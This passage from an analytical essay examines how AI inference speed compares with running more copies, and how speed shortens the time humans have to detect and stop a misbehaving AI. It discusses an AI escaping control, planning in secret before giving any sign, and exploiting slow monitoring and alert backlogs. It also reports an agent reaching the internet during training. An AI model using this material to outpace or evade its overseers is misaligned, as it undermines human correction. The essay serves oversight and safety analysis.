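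**Memory on the chip.** GPUs keep most of their data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras makes a dinner-plate-sized chip with 44 gigabytes of memory next to its calculating circuits. Dean puts that memory's bandwidth at about 5,800 times that of an H100 GPU. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 on these chips at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU service.

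That gain is much smaller than the difference in bandwidth, because faster memory doesn't remove the other delays. Erdil notes that chips from Groq, another maker of fast hardware, had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but wrote only two to three times as fast. *LIMINAL* (2025) found in simulations that doubling or quadrupling bandwidth helps a lot, but further increases help less and less because the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that even a single H100, serving one copy of a small model, used only 27% of its bandwidth, mainly because the computer's ordinary processor took time to launch each small operation.

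On-chip memory also holds little data for the space it takes up. If Cerebras stored Kimi K2.6 at half a byte per weight, the weights alone would fill more than eleven of its chips. Twelve chips would have room left for the contexts of only about a hundred copies at 8,500 tokens each. At Dean's estimate of $2 million to $3 million per chip, the twelve would cost $24 million to $36 million.

A small, fast model can draft ahead for a large one by guessing the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in parallel in one step, as it does when it reads a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts 80% of guesses and the small one drafts five at a time, each step yields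 about 3.7 tokens on average.

Erdil estimates that drafting roughly doubles the speed of a 405-billion-weight model for a slightly higher cost per token. Epoch AI estimates that it makes the writing phase about three times as fast. Drafting helps fast copies most, because checking the drafts uses computing capacity that small batches leave idle. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 real test runs and found a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which would limit a GPU rack to 200 steps per second however few copies it served. At three tokens per step, the limit would be 600 tokens per second.

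*LLMs can be faster* describes the same idea on a larger scale. While an AI system waits for a user to answer a question, spare copies can plan for each of the most likely answers, which sometimes lets the system reply as soon as the user responds.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. A single copy therefore fetches only a small part of the model at each step. In a large batch, different copies use different experts, so the chips fetch nearly all of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, Erdil's formula implies that a lone copy fetches 3% of the expert weights at each step, while a batch of 100 fetches about 96%. Sparsity therefore speeds up small batches more than large ones.

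**Separate hardware for reading and writing.** Reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation, while writing an answer takes a lot of fetching from memory, so a chip designed for one is partly wasted on the other. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), published in November, reports that the company now uses AMD GPUs to read prompts and its own chips to write the answers. Cerebras says this raised throughput per megawatt fivefold with no loss of speed. It took the measurements in one afternoon, on an open model much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and compared the results with its own earlier setup, not with GPUs. If the gain holds for larger models, the same power would support five times as many fast copies. Cerebras plans to use the arrangement across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027.

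### Who can buy speed

A moderate speedup is cheap and widely available. Anthropic charges double to run Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed, or $16 per million tokens read and $80 per million written. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, individual subscribers can turn it on with one command if they pay for extra usage. The fast version of GPT-6 Astra also costs double. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists it at $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, with a speed of 84 tokens per second, while OpenAI charges $10 and $50 at standard speed.

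The premium has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By Steinhardt's rule, running 2.5 times as fast should make each token cost about 1.6 times as much. Today's premium is close to that, so Anthropic probably charged much of the earlier premium for profit or to ration scarce capacity.

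At $80 per million tokens, a copy writing 130 tokens per second costs about $37 an hour, not counting what it reads. A small company or a criminal group could easily afford that. Customers can also buy higher speeds. OpenAI launched Ultrafast first in its developer interface, and the reseller Opper now lists an ultrafast setting for GPT-6 Astra that customers can choose for each request.

Buying fast tokens from a provider is still much easier than producing them. A person who stole a frontier model's weights would need many chips with very fast links between them to run it at top speed. Scattered hacked computers couldn't run it that fast. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that an AI that escaped its developer's control would run far slower than the AI systems people could use to hunt it down, unless it found specialised hardware to take over. The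 fastest copies are therefore likely to run in the data centres of large companies, at least for now.

### Whether a developer would choose speed

Commercial incentives favour speed mainly when a person is waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that services for human users typically aim to produce a token every 50 to 100 milliseconds, which limits how many requests they can batch together. When no one is watching the text appear, an operator can use larger batches and get more output from each chip. This is mildly reassuring, because unattended agents will often run more slowly.

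Customers have valued speed highly, however. Erdil found that 2024 prices and speeds fitted a model in which a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a customer would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. If that were true of all work, nearly everyone would pay double for 2.5 times the speed, and Anthropic would have little reason to recommend standard speed for anything. The estimate probably fits chat and coding with a person at the keyboard better than it fits agents working overnight.

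An AI company automating its own research has stronger reasons to want speed, since it may be racing competitors and some of its work has to be done in sequence. Dean expects such a company to value speed and numbers about equally through 2027, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second early that year and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end. Dean expects it to favor speed more in 2028, as additional copies become less useful. Dean calls this preference a naive speculation, and it depends on a scenario in which AI research accelerates dramatically.

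A chip shortage, however, would make fast copies more expensive, because each one would displace more work that customers would have paid for. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, although its estimates of demand are very uncertain.

But a developer can run some of its chips fast and the rest slow. In Dean's example, ten of the thousand chips could run ten copies at 1,350 tokens per second, while the other 990 ran 435,600 copies at 45. The developer would give up 1% of its slow copies and gain ten fast ones, each writing more in a minute than a person could read in four hours.

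## What speed achieves that numbers cannot, and where it stops

In Dean's example, a developer gives up 440 slow copies for every copy that runs 30 times as fast. This trade can be worthwhile because 440 copies rarely finish a job 440 times sooner than one copy does. Some steps have to wait for others, and workers repeat one another's efforts and spend time communicating.

### Why extra copies lose value

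Extra workers can't shorten a chain of dependent steps, such as the 1,000-step job that left 99 of 100 copies idle. Computer scientists call a problem inherently serial if more processors cannot speed it up much. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at each tick according to the states of their neighbours. A million processors can update a million cells in parallel, but for some automata nobody knows how to find the state after 1,000 ticks without working through the 999 before it. The paper also lists some physical systems and practical problems in which each decision depends on the one before.

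Even when a job has no long chain of steps, copies may duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling every input lets a manufacturer make at least twice as many goods, but a research director who does the same may get the same paper twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

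Suppose 100 copies each pick one of 100 equally promising approaches at random. On average, they will try only about 63 of them. Copies of one model would probably do worse, because they tend to choose the same ideas. Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. One copy running 100 times as fast could try all 100 approaches in the same clock time, if it kept a record of what it had tried.

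Workers must coordinate to avoid duplicating work, and that takes time too. Ten workers form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 workers form 4,950. Suppose a job has 1,000 hours of work that workers can divide freely, but each worker must spend six minutes keeping up with every colleague. Ten workers finish in about 101 hours and 100 workers in about 20. A thousand workers take about 101 hours, nearly all of it spent keeping up. If the job were 100 times larger, the fastest team would have 1,000 workers and need about 200 hours. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) derives the same pattern for teams of people directing AI agents, in which the time to finish grows at best with the square root of the job's size.

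If the workers are AI copies, running them faster shortens the coordination as well as the work, because they also read and write their messages faster. If the 100 workers in this example all ran twice as fast, they would finish in 10 hours.

### The parallelization penalty

Economists often express all these losses as a single exponent. If N copies each run at speed s, then

rate = s × N^λ

where the rate is how fast the whole job advances and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the copies doubles the rate. If λ is 0, extra copies achieve nothing. The further λ falls below 1, the larger the parallelization penalty. Speed has no exponent, because a team that does everything twice as fast reaches every stage in half the time.

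A λ of 0.4 is a harsh penalty by the standards of the debate over automated AI research, and the figure may come from studies of software engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a milder 0.75. Even with that penalty, it estimates that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could produce more than 300 years of technological progress at the ordinary pace.

| λ | Gain from 100 times the copies | Gain from 100 times the speed | Increase in copies needed to match 100 times the speed | Effect of turning every 125 copies into one copy 25 times as fast |
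|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold | rate falls to 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 32-fold | 100-fold | 460-fold | rate falls to 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 6.3-fold | 100-fold | 100,000-fold | rate rises to 3.6 |

The last column uses Steinhardt's rule for a fixed stock of chips, which lets a developer trade k³ copies for one copy that runs k² times as fast. The trade multiplies the rate by k^(2 − 3λ), so it speeds up the job only when λ is below two thirds. If λ is 0.75, making every copy faster this way would slow the job down. Multiplying speed always helps at least as much as multiplying copies by the same factor, but the gain may not make up for the copies given up.

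AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is the source of the SlowCorp thought experiment. With λ at 0.4, the paper's automated company would gain about fivefold from having 50 times the staff and fiftyfold from having staff who work 50 times as fast.

Measurements of λ for AI agents are scarce. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave a coding agent 16 GPUs and had it improve a script for training a neural network. The agent ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time. In one round it tested six widths for the model and picked the best, which would have taken six rounds with one GPU. It reached its best result in about 8 hours, compared with about 72 in a simulation that ran the experiments one at a time. A ninefold gain from 16 times the hardware corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8. That penalty is mild, but a single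 agent ran all the experiments, so the test involved no coordination between researchers.

λ probably also depends on how much clock time the team has. Over ten years, a large team can train specialists, build shared tools and split a field into separate problems. Over a weekend it has to use whatever division of labour it already has. Speed is therefore likely to have its greatest advantage over numbers in the short stretches of clock time that matter most for the danger claim.

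### A ceiling on parallel research

Even a low λ may overstate what very large numbers of copies can achieve. With λ at 0.4, the formula implies that a factory could make a year's worth of improvements in ten minutes if it had about 600 billion times as many engineers. Trammell rejects this kind of extrapolation. The engineers would have to identify possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds, and with today's tools no number of engineers could finish those rounds in ten minutes.

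In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the effort available from people or AI copies, up to the most that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Trammell calls these tools *parallelization technology*. One example would be an accurate simulator of a robot factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, Trammell's example is Anthropic's work on teams of agents.

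Trammell thinks this ceiling has seldom mattered, because researchers were scarcer than ways to use them. It may matter much more once AI can do AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Standard models predict that this loop will lead to an intelligence explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than research effort has grown.

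With a ceiling, the result also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of effective researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, though less quickly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

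Running every experiment at once wouldn't remove the ceiling on AI research. Some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs but don't shorten each run. Researchers must also learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating plans. AI copies may be much better at this than people, because they can start with the same context and share code and logs without years of training. Trammell expects this advantage to raise the ceiling a great deal once, when AI takes over from human researchers, but not to remove it.

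Trammell gives no numerical estimate of λ or of how fast the ceiling rises, and notes that hardly anyone has studied the question. One proposed experiment would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. It would show at what group size extra agents began to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools changed that size. The history of improvements in training efficiency could also help, by showing whether they depend on one another. If each one works without the others, researchers could have found them all at once, but if they build on one another, researchers probably had to find them in order.

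Trammell concludes that the ceiling may neither prevent nor delay an intelligence explosion, but that forecasters need to know how fast the ceiling rises before they can say when an explosion would happen. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance if each copy developed better judgement about which experiments to run.

Faster copies avoid part of this problem because they can analyze the last experiment and plan the next one sooner without anyone having to divide the work, but they still have to wait for each experiment to run.

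### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to this rule, which dates from 1967. If a fraction f of a job's time becomes S times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times faster. Even if S is infinite, the gain can't exceed 1 / (1 − f). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast, and infinite speed would raise that only to 1.67. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide, has a humbler example. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their hours on web searches, making the searches 10% faster saves about 0.05% of their time.

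Er reports a July 2026 GDPval test in which Ultrafast finished office tasks 5.6 times as fast as ordinary service, which allows a similar calculation for a frontier model. If the full 14-fold gain in token speed applied, setting the formula equal to 5.6 gives f = 0.88, so generating tokens took about 88% of the time on ordinary service. The times for a task that used to take 100 minutes would be as follows.

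| Token speed | Minutes generating tokens | Minutes on everything else | Total minutes | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 11.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 14 times | 6.3 | 11.5 | 17.9 | 5.6 |
| 28 times | 3.2 | 11.5 | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| Infinite | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 8.7 |

Doubling the token speed again would save only about three minutes, and even infinite speed would make the task less than nine times as fast as it was on ordinary service. That limit is uncertain because it assumes tokens came 14 times as fast, which is the advertised maximum. If they came eight times as fast in the test, generating them took 94% of the original time and the limit is about 16. Engineers could also shorten the rest of the task, and they have a strong reason to work on it next, because its share of the total time rises from 12% to 65% when the tokens speed up.

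Amdahl's law also assumes that a job needs all its parts in fixed amounts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this in a model of research where AI can do a share α of the tasks and only people can do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity levels off at

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human labour and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to 0, capacity stops at about ten times what the people could achieve alone, just as Amdahl's law implies. If σ is one half, it stops at 100 times. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI can accelerate a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how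 productive it is at them.

People are often the slow part, because they have to explain what they want and check what they get. In one of Liang's simulations, checking a decision takes a person a twentieth as much effort as specifying it. An agent that correctly guesses 99% of what the person wants cuts the person's effort about 17-fold compared with an agent that guesses nothing. Running the agent faster would not reduce that effort further.

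That limit applies to an AI that does what people ask. Liang's model leaves out agents that pursue their own goals, which wouldn't need people to specify or approve their work. An AI acting against its operators could therefore have a higher speed limit than the same AI working for them.

### Eighteen reboots

In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, fixed a bug in the driver for an Intel graphics card with the help of an AI. According to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, the bug made the login screen's software restart endlessly. The driver rounded a number up instead of down, and so treated a reserved part of the card's memory as free. The fix changed one line, but finding that line took Torvalds and the AI 18 reboots and 24 patches that made the system report more about what it was doing.

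Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, compares this with a new Cerebras machine that runs a small open model at more than 4,400 tokens per second. An agent's running time includes reading the prompt, writing tokens, running tools and waiting for their results. The new machine greatly shortens the writing time, but a reboot takes as long as before. Suppose each reboot took five minutes, including the time to trigger the fault and collect the report. Eighteen reboots would take an hour and a half even if the AI wrote its patches instantly. Extra copies would not have helped much either if each patch depended on the result of the last reboot.

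The AI also kept giving up, and running it faster would only have made it give up sooner. In the note with the fix, which Willison (2026) quotes, Torvalds credits the AI with much of the "grunt-work" but adds that it declared the bug unsolvable several times and suggested writing a report instead. It carried on only because he pushed it.

### Waiting for the physical world and for people

The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that faster thought cannot speed up progress much, because slower processes will soon limit it. Liang lists laboratory experiments, clinical trials, shipping, user interviews and regulatory approval among the things AI agents can't hurry. An AI might design a perfect drug in seconds, but the trials would still take years. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and an optimist about AI in biology, expects AI to fit a century of biological progress into five to ten years,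 a 10- to 20-fold acceleration. AI models already outpace a person typing by a much larger factor.

A fast AI can sometimes finish sooner by choosing a plan with more thinking and less waiting, even one that people would reject as too laborious. Suppose one plan needs 10 hours of thinking and 90 hours of waiting, while another needs 1,000 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting. A person would choose the first, which takes 100 hours instead of 1,010. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would need just over 90 hours for the first plan but only 20 for the second. Amdahl's law limits its improvement on the first plan to 11 per cent, because the waiting takes just as long, but by switching plans it finishes five times as fast as the person.

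In the driver case, better-designed probes might have gathered more information from each reboot, so that fewer reboots were needed. An AI could also replace some physical tests with simulations, study old data more thoroughly, or prepare for each possible outcome of a test while waiting for the result. Liang mentions the related Gustafson's law, which says that people with more processors often take on larger problems in the same time instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

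Thinking faster cannot remove some delays, however. A simulator is only as accurate as the measurements it uses, and someone has to make those first. If a plan needs a particular official's signature, the AI still has to wait for the official to read the document. Running more copies can be more useful than speed here, since a thousand slow copies can wait for a thousand people at once. An AI whose plan is mainly to persuade people would gain little from thinking at 1,000 times human speed instead of 100.

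This objection therefore reduces the danger more for some harmful tasks than for others. It is strong when the AI needs to build a factory, and much weaker when the AI can carry out its whole plan on computers it can already reach.

### A dog's mind run fast

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised a different doubt in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it wouldn't, because speed only multiplies the abilities a mind already has.

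Vinge still considered speed dangerous. In the same essay, he imagines a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Unlike the dog, this prisoner already understands locks and captors. Vinge argues that the prisoner could, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, think of helpful-sounding advice that would lead the captors to open the door. Three years at that speed is about 95 seconds of clock time.

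Current AI models are much closer to the prisoner than to the dog on tasks such as programming and office work. They also have odd gaps, and the AI that kept giving up on Torvalds's bug shows how a gap can waste speed. An AI can partly make up for weak judgement by trying many times if it has an easy way to check the results. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works. But 300 slow copies could make those attempts in parallel. Speed is better than numbers only when the AI uses what it learned from each failure in its next attempt.

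Without a good check, speed can make poor judgement more harmful. Nakamura warns that a fast agent with a bad plan can use up its tool calls and alter its working files before anyone notices that it never had a testable theory.

### Faster models tend to be weaker

A larger model usually reasons better but takes longer over each token, so the fastest AI and the cleverest AI may be different systems. OpenAI's range reflects this trade-off. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. Danger may require both speed and ability, and a developer may not be able to maximise both.

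Er says Ultrafast resolves this trade-off because it runs Sol itself and showed no loss of quality on the GDPval test. That is largely right for customers who can get access, but the company running the chips now gives up copies instead of quality to gain speed. The trade-off with quality also returns at higher speeds. The small open model in Nakamura's comparison runs about six times as fast as Sol does on Ultrafast, though on newer hardware.

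Models of a given speed are also becoming more capable. OpenAI describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at half the price. A harmful task does not get harder each time a better model appears, so a fast model can become good enough for it even if fast models are always weaker than the best slow models of their day. Once that happens, a slower model's greater ability matters little unless that model is defending against the fast one.

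### Diminishing returns to thinking time

Extra thinking also helps less as it accumulates. Chess programs gain roughly a fixed number of rating points each time their thinking time doubles, so going from one minute to two minutes helps about as much as going from one hour to two hours. Similarly, doubling the tokens GPT-6 Astra used on each task raised its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only two points.

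A small gain in strength can still decide a contest. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many game points. Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 50 rating points. A program with 100 times as long to think would then lead an otherwise identical program by about 330 rating points and score about 87% of the available game points. With twice as long, it would score about 57%.

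Long thought is also unusually useful in chess, because a program can work out the exact result of any move without playing it. In most real problems, a mind that has learned what it can from the available evidence must gather more, and further thinking may add nothing until it does.

Diminishing returns from longer thinking affect people too, and people have less time to think. At 100 times human speed, a copy fits a year of continuous thought into less than four days. Even if the second half of that year adds little, the people trying to anticipate the copy's plan have had less than four days, and they need some of that time for sleep.

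## How speed shortens the time people have to respond

To correct an AI system that is doing something harmful, people have to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Each stage takes time, and a fast AI can do a lot of thinking in that time unless it has to wait. Researchers have hardly measured these stages for people overseeing AI, but they have timed security analysts and drivers. Nuclear safety experts also recommend a time limit for diagnosing accidents, and OpenAI has published some figures for its staff.

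### How long each stage takes

Machines can detect trouble very quickly if they know what to look for. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) tested a security tool that raises an alert when it counts 25 suspicious events within ten seconds. When ten such events arrived every second, the tool sent its alert an average of 2.31 seconds after the first one. Nearly all of that delay was spent waiting for the 25 events, which take about that long to arrive.

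Detection takes much longer when the trouble looks like ordinary activity, or when nobody reads the alert. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a security breach. It also describes a major breach at the American retailer Target, where the security software raised alerts but they went unnoticed among so many others.

Analysts in a working security team need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, according to *SherAgent* (2026). More than half of the alerts in that study were the first of their kind, so the analysts had no earlier case to compare them with. Nuclear operators have a similar amount of time, since the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that they diagnose an accident within 15 minutes of its first indication (*Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*). By then the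 reactor has already shut itself down, because its control rods drop in automatically when readings leave their set limits. The operators can therefore think without the reactor running at full power.

Estimates of analysts' effort are rough. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) assumes that half the work on an alert goes into analysis, 20% into sorting and 30% into writing it up, but it bases those shares on practitioners' experience because there is no standard way to measure them. Most industry figures are for elapsed time instead. Elapsed time is more useful for judging whether people can stop an AI, because an alert that needs 15 minutes of work may first go unread for three hours.

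Deciding is the hardest stage to time separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets that cover understanding and deciding together. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

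People who already know what to do can take seconds to act. Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that drivers in 520 cases from earlier research took an average of 2.72 seconds to start steering or braking deliberately. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers took far longer, so a system that allows only the average time will fail many people. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 to regain control. The slowest press took 5.55 seconds and the slowest recovery took 21.2.

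OpenAI has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room* and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. But the 35 seconds cover only the last stage, after staff have decided to act. If staff used the full hour that OpenAI's August targets allow before pausing an activity, the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total.

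In a real incident, the response took longer than those targets. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the public internet during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first contacted an outside service successfully, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster alarm could have saved at most about 12 minutes, because most of the delay came after the alert had been acknowledged.

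### The response window

People can correct an AI only if they complete all four stages before the response window closes and correction no longer works. While they respond, a copy that never has to wait gets

human-equivalent time = speed multiple × human response time

If a copy of an AI thinks at ten times human speed and people take an hour to respond, the copy has the equivalent of ten hours to think. It could use that time to finish what it was doing, or to work out how to get around the people trying to stop it.

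Speed also makes the window itself shorter. Suppose that when the first sign appears, the AI still needs P hours of human-equivalent thought to put the harm beyond correction, and must also spend E hours waiting for things it can't hurry, such as a slow program or a delivery. If it can't think usefully while it waits, then at a speed multiple of s

response window = P / s + E

Suppose that P is 40 hours and E is two. The window would be as follows.

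| Speed multiple | Response window | A response taking 2 hours 42 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 hours | in time |
| 10 | 6 hours | in time |
| 89 | 2 hours 27 minutes | too late |
| 1,000 | 2 hours 2 minutes | too late |

The last column uses the response time from the September incident, counted from the agent's first successful contact. In this example, that response would be in time against an AI running at up to about 57 times human speed. A one-hour response would be in time at any speed, because the AI has to wait two hours however fast it thinks. Extra speed can therefore make a response too late only if the response takes longer than the AI has to wait. If the AI has nothing to wait for, doubling its speed halves the time people have to respond.

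An AI thinking at human speed could also shorten the window by doing most of its planning before it gives any sign. If only five of the 40 hours of thought remained when the first sign appeared, the window would be seven hours instead of 42. A patient AI could therefore get much of the same benefit as a fast one, provided nobody noticed its planning. Speed is a clearer advantage when the AI has to react to events it couldn't plan for, such as a defender closing the route it was using.

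### Human delays in AI time

The table converts some human delays into AI time for one copy running at 750 tokens per second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service. This is 89 times human speed if people think at Korba's rate for clipped inner speech. A working year is 52 weeks of 40 hours.

| Human delay | Clock time | Tokens the copy could write | Human-equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
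| A driver takes over from automation, on average | 2.72 seconds | 2,000 | 4 minutes |
| OpenAI's system halts a model after a decision | 35 seconds | 26,000 | 52 minutes |
| A security analyst investigates one serious alert | 10 to 20 minutes | 450,000 to 900,000 | 15 to 30 hours |
| Nuclear operators diagnose an accident (recommended limit) | 15 minutes | 675,000 | 22 hours |
| OpenAI's teams rule out a false alarm or pause the activity (target) | 30 minutes | 1.35 million | 45 hours |
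| First contact to shutdown in the September incident | 2 hours 42 minutes | 7.3 million | 6 working weeks |
| A developer reports an imminent danger to life (New York and California) | 24 hours | 65 million | 1 working year |
| A developer reports a critical safety incident to New York | 72 hours | 194 million | 3 working years |
| A developer reports a critical safety incident to California | 15 days | 972 million | 15 working years |

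The last three delays come from state laws on frontier AI. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version of New York's act in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly counts them from the incident, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts them from when the incident is discovered. In both states, any time before the developer notices the incident therefore adds to the delay.

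For some serious incidents, Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets much shorter deadlines than California's 15 days. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. For an AI running at 89 times human speed, two days is about two working years and five days is about five.

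These deadlines limit how late a government may learn of an incident. A developer may still stop its model immediately, so the 15 years need not pass before anyone acts. But the deadlines matter if the developer can't contain the problem alone or would rather not admit to it. People outside the company may then learn of the incident only when the report arrives, and they still have to understand it and decide what to do. Both states require an office to review the reports, but the reporting sections of the two laws set no deadline for the review.

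The times in the last column are upper bounds, because an agent has to wait for the programs it runs, for websites to load and often for people to answer. In the GDPval test of office tasks, a copy on Ultrafast probably spent about 35% of its time generating tokens. If the same share applied here, OpenAI's 35-second halt would allow 18 minutes of human-equivalent time instead of 52, and New York's deadline would allow about one working year instead of three.

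The choice of human rate makes an even larger difference. Ultrafast is only eight times as fast as a person by Korba's estimate for inner speech written out in full. The 35 seconds then equal less than five minutes of human thinking, the 72 hours equal 14 working weeks, and the 15 days equal about 17 working months. Most AI systems are also much slower than Ultrafast. At 45 tokens per second, the speed of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary service, the 35 seconds equal about three minutes even at Korba's lower rate.

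If the model is slower or the human baseline more generous, a halt that takes 35 seconds leaves an AI little time to do anything complicated. But a delay of several days allows weeks or months of work under any of these assumptions except constant waiting. The most worrying delays are therefore the ones that depend on organisations.

### What one reviewer can follow

A person could hardly speed up detection by watching the AI's output as it appears, because Ultrafast produces text 142 times as fast as people read. A person reading without a break would see about 0.7% of what one copy wrote. In an eight-hour shift, the reader would read about 114,000 words, which the copy writes in less than three and a half minutes.

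Reading everything that one copy wrote around the clock would take about 600 full-time employees, and even they couldn't follow its work live. If they divided the output into 1,000-word passages, each passage would take someone just over four minutes to read, and in that time the copy would write another 142,000 words. Shorter passages would reduce the delay, but each reader would then see less of the argument and find it harder to tell whether anything was wrong. Someone checking the end of a long plan also has to know how it began, so some of the reviewing must be done in order, and hiring more reviewers doesn't speed up that part.

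Developers already automate continuous monitoring. OpenAI runs detectors on every token its monitored models generate and passes suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. People get involved when those systems raise an alert. This allows developers to search more output than people could read, but the person who receives an alert still needs just as long to understand it.

A person can also notice some problems without reading everything. If an AI deletes a database, one line in a log may be enough. Reading speed limits oversight most when the harm comes from a combination of many steps that each look harmless.

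### More copies cause a different problem

Running more copies at human speed gives people more to watch. If 142 copies each write at the speed a person reads, they produce as much text as one copy on Ultrafast and need as many reviewers. But each reviewer can keep up with one copy from beginning to end and interrupt it as soon as something looks wrong.

The slow copies also can't speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. If people take two hours to respond, each slow copy gets two hours of thinking, while a copy running at 89 times human speed gets the equivalent of 178. The slow copies could still do a lot of damage in that time through work that divides easily, such as sending thousands of fraudulent messages.

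Large numbers can still slow the response by overloading the people who make it. The security team that *SherAgent* studied gets hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or nine to ten analysts working eight-hour shifts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes alert fatigue to rules written to miss nothing, which flag more than analysts can check.

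Suppose four analysts can each handle four alerts an hour, and a developer starts so many new copies that alerts rise from 16 an hour to 20. The backlog then grows by four an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 32 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits two hours before anyone opens it.

So running more copies can lengthen the time people take to respond, and running them faster increases what each copy can do in that time. A developer that runs many fast copies gets both effects. Suppose the two-hour queue comes on top of a 15-minute investigation. The copy responsible for the newest alert then has two and a quarter hours to think if it runs at human speed, or the equivalent of about 200 hours if it runs at 89 times human speed.

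### Critch's slow-motion video

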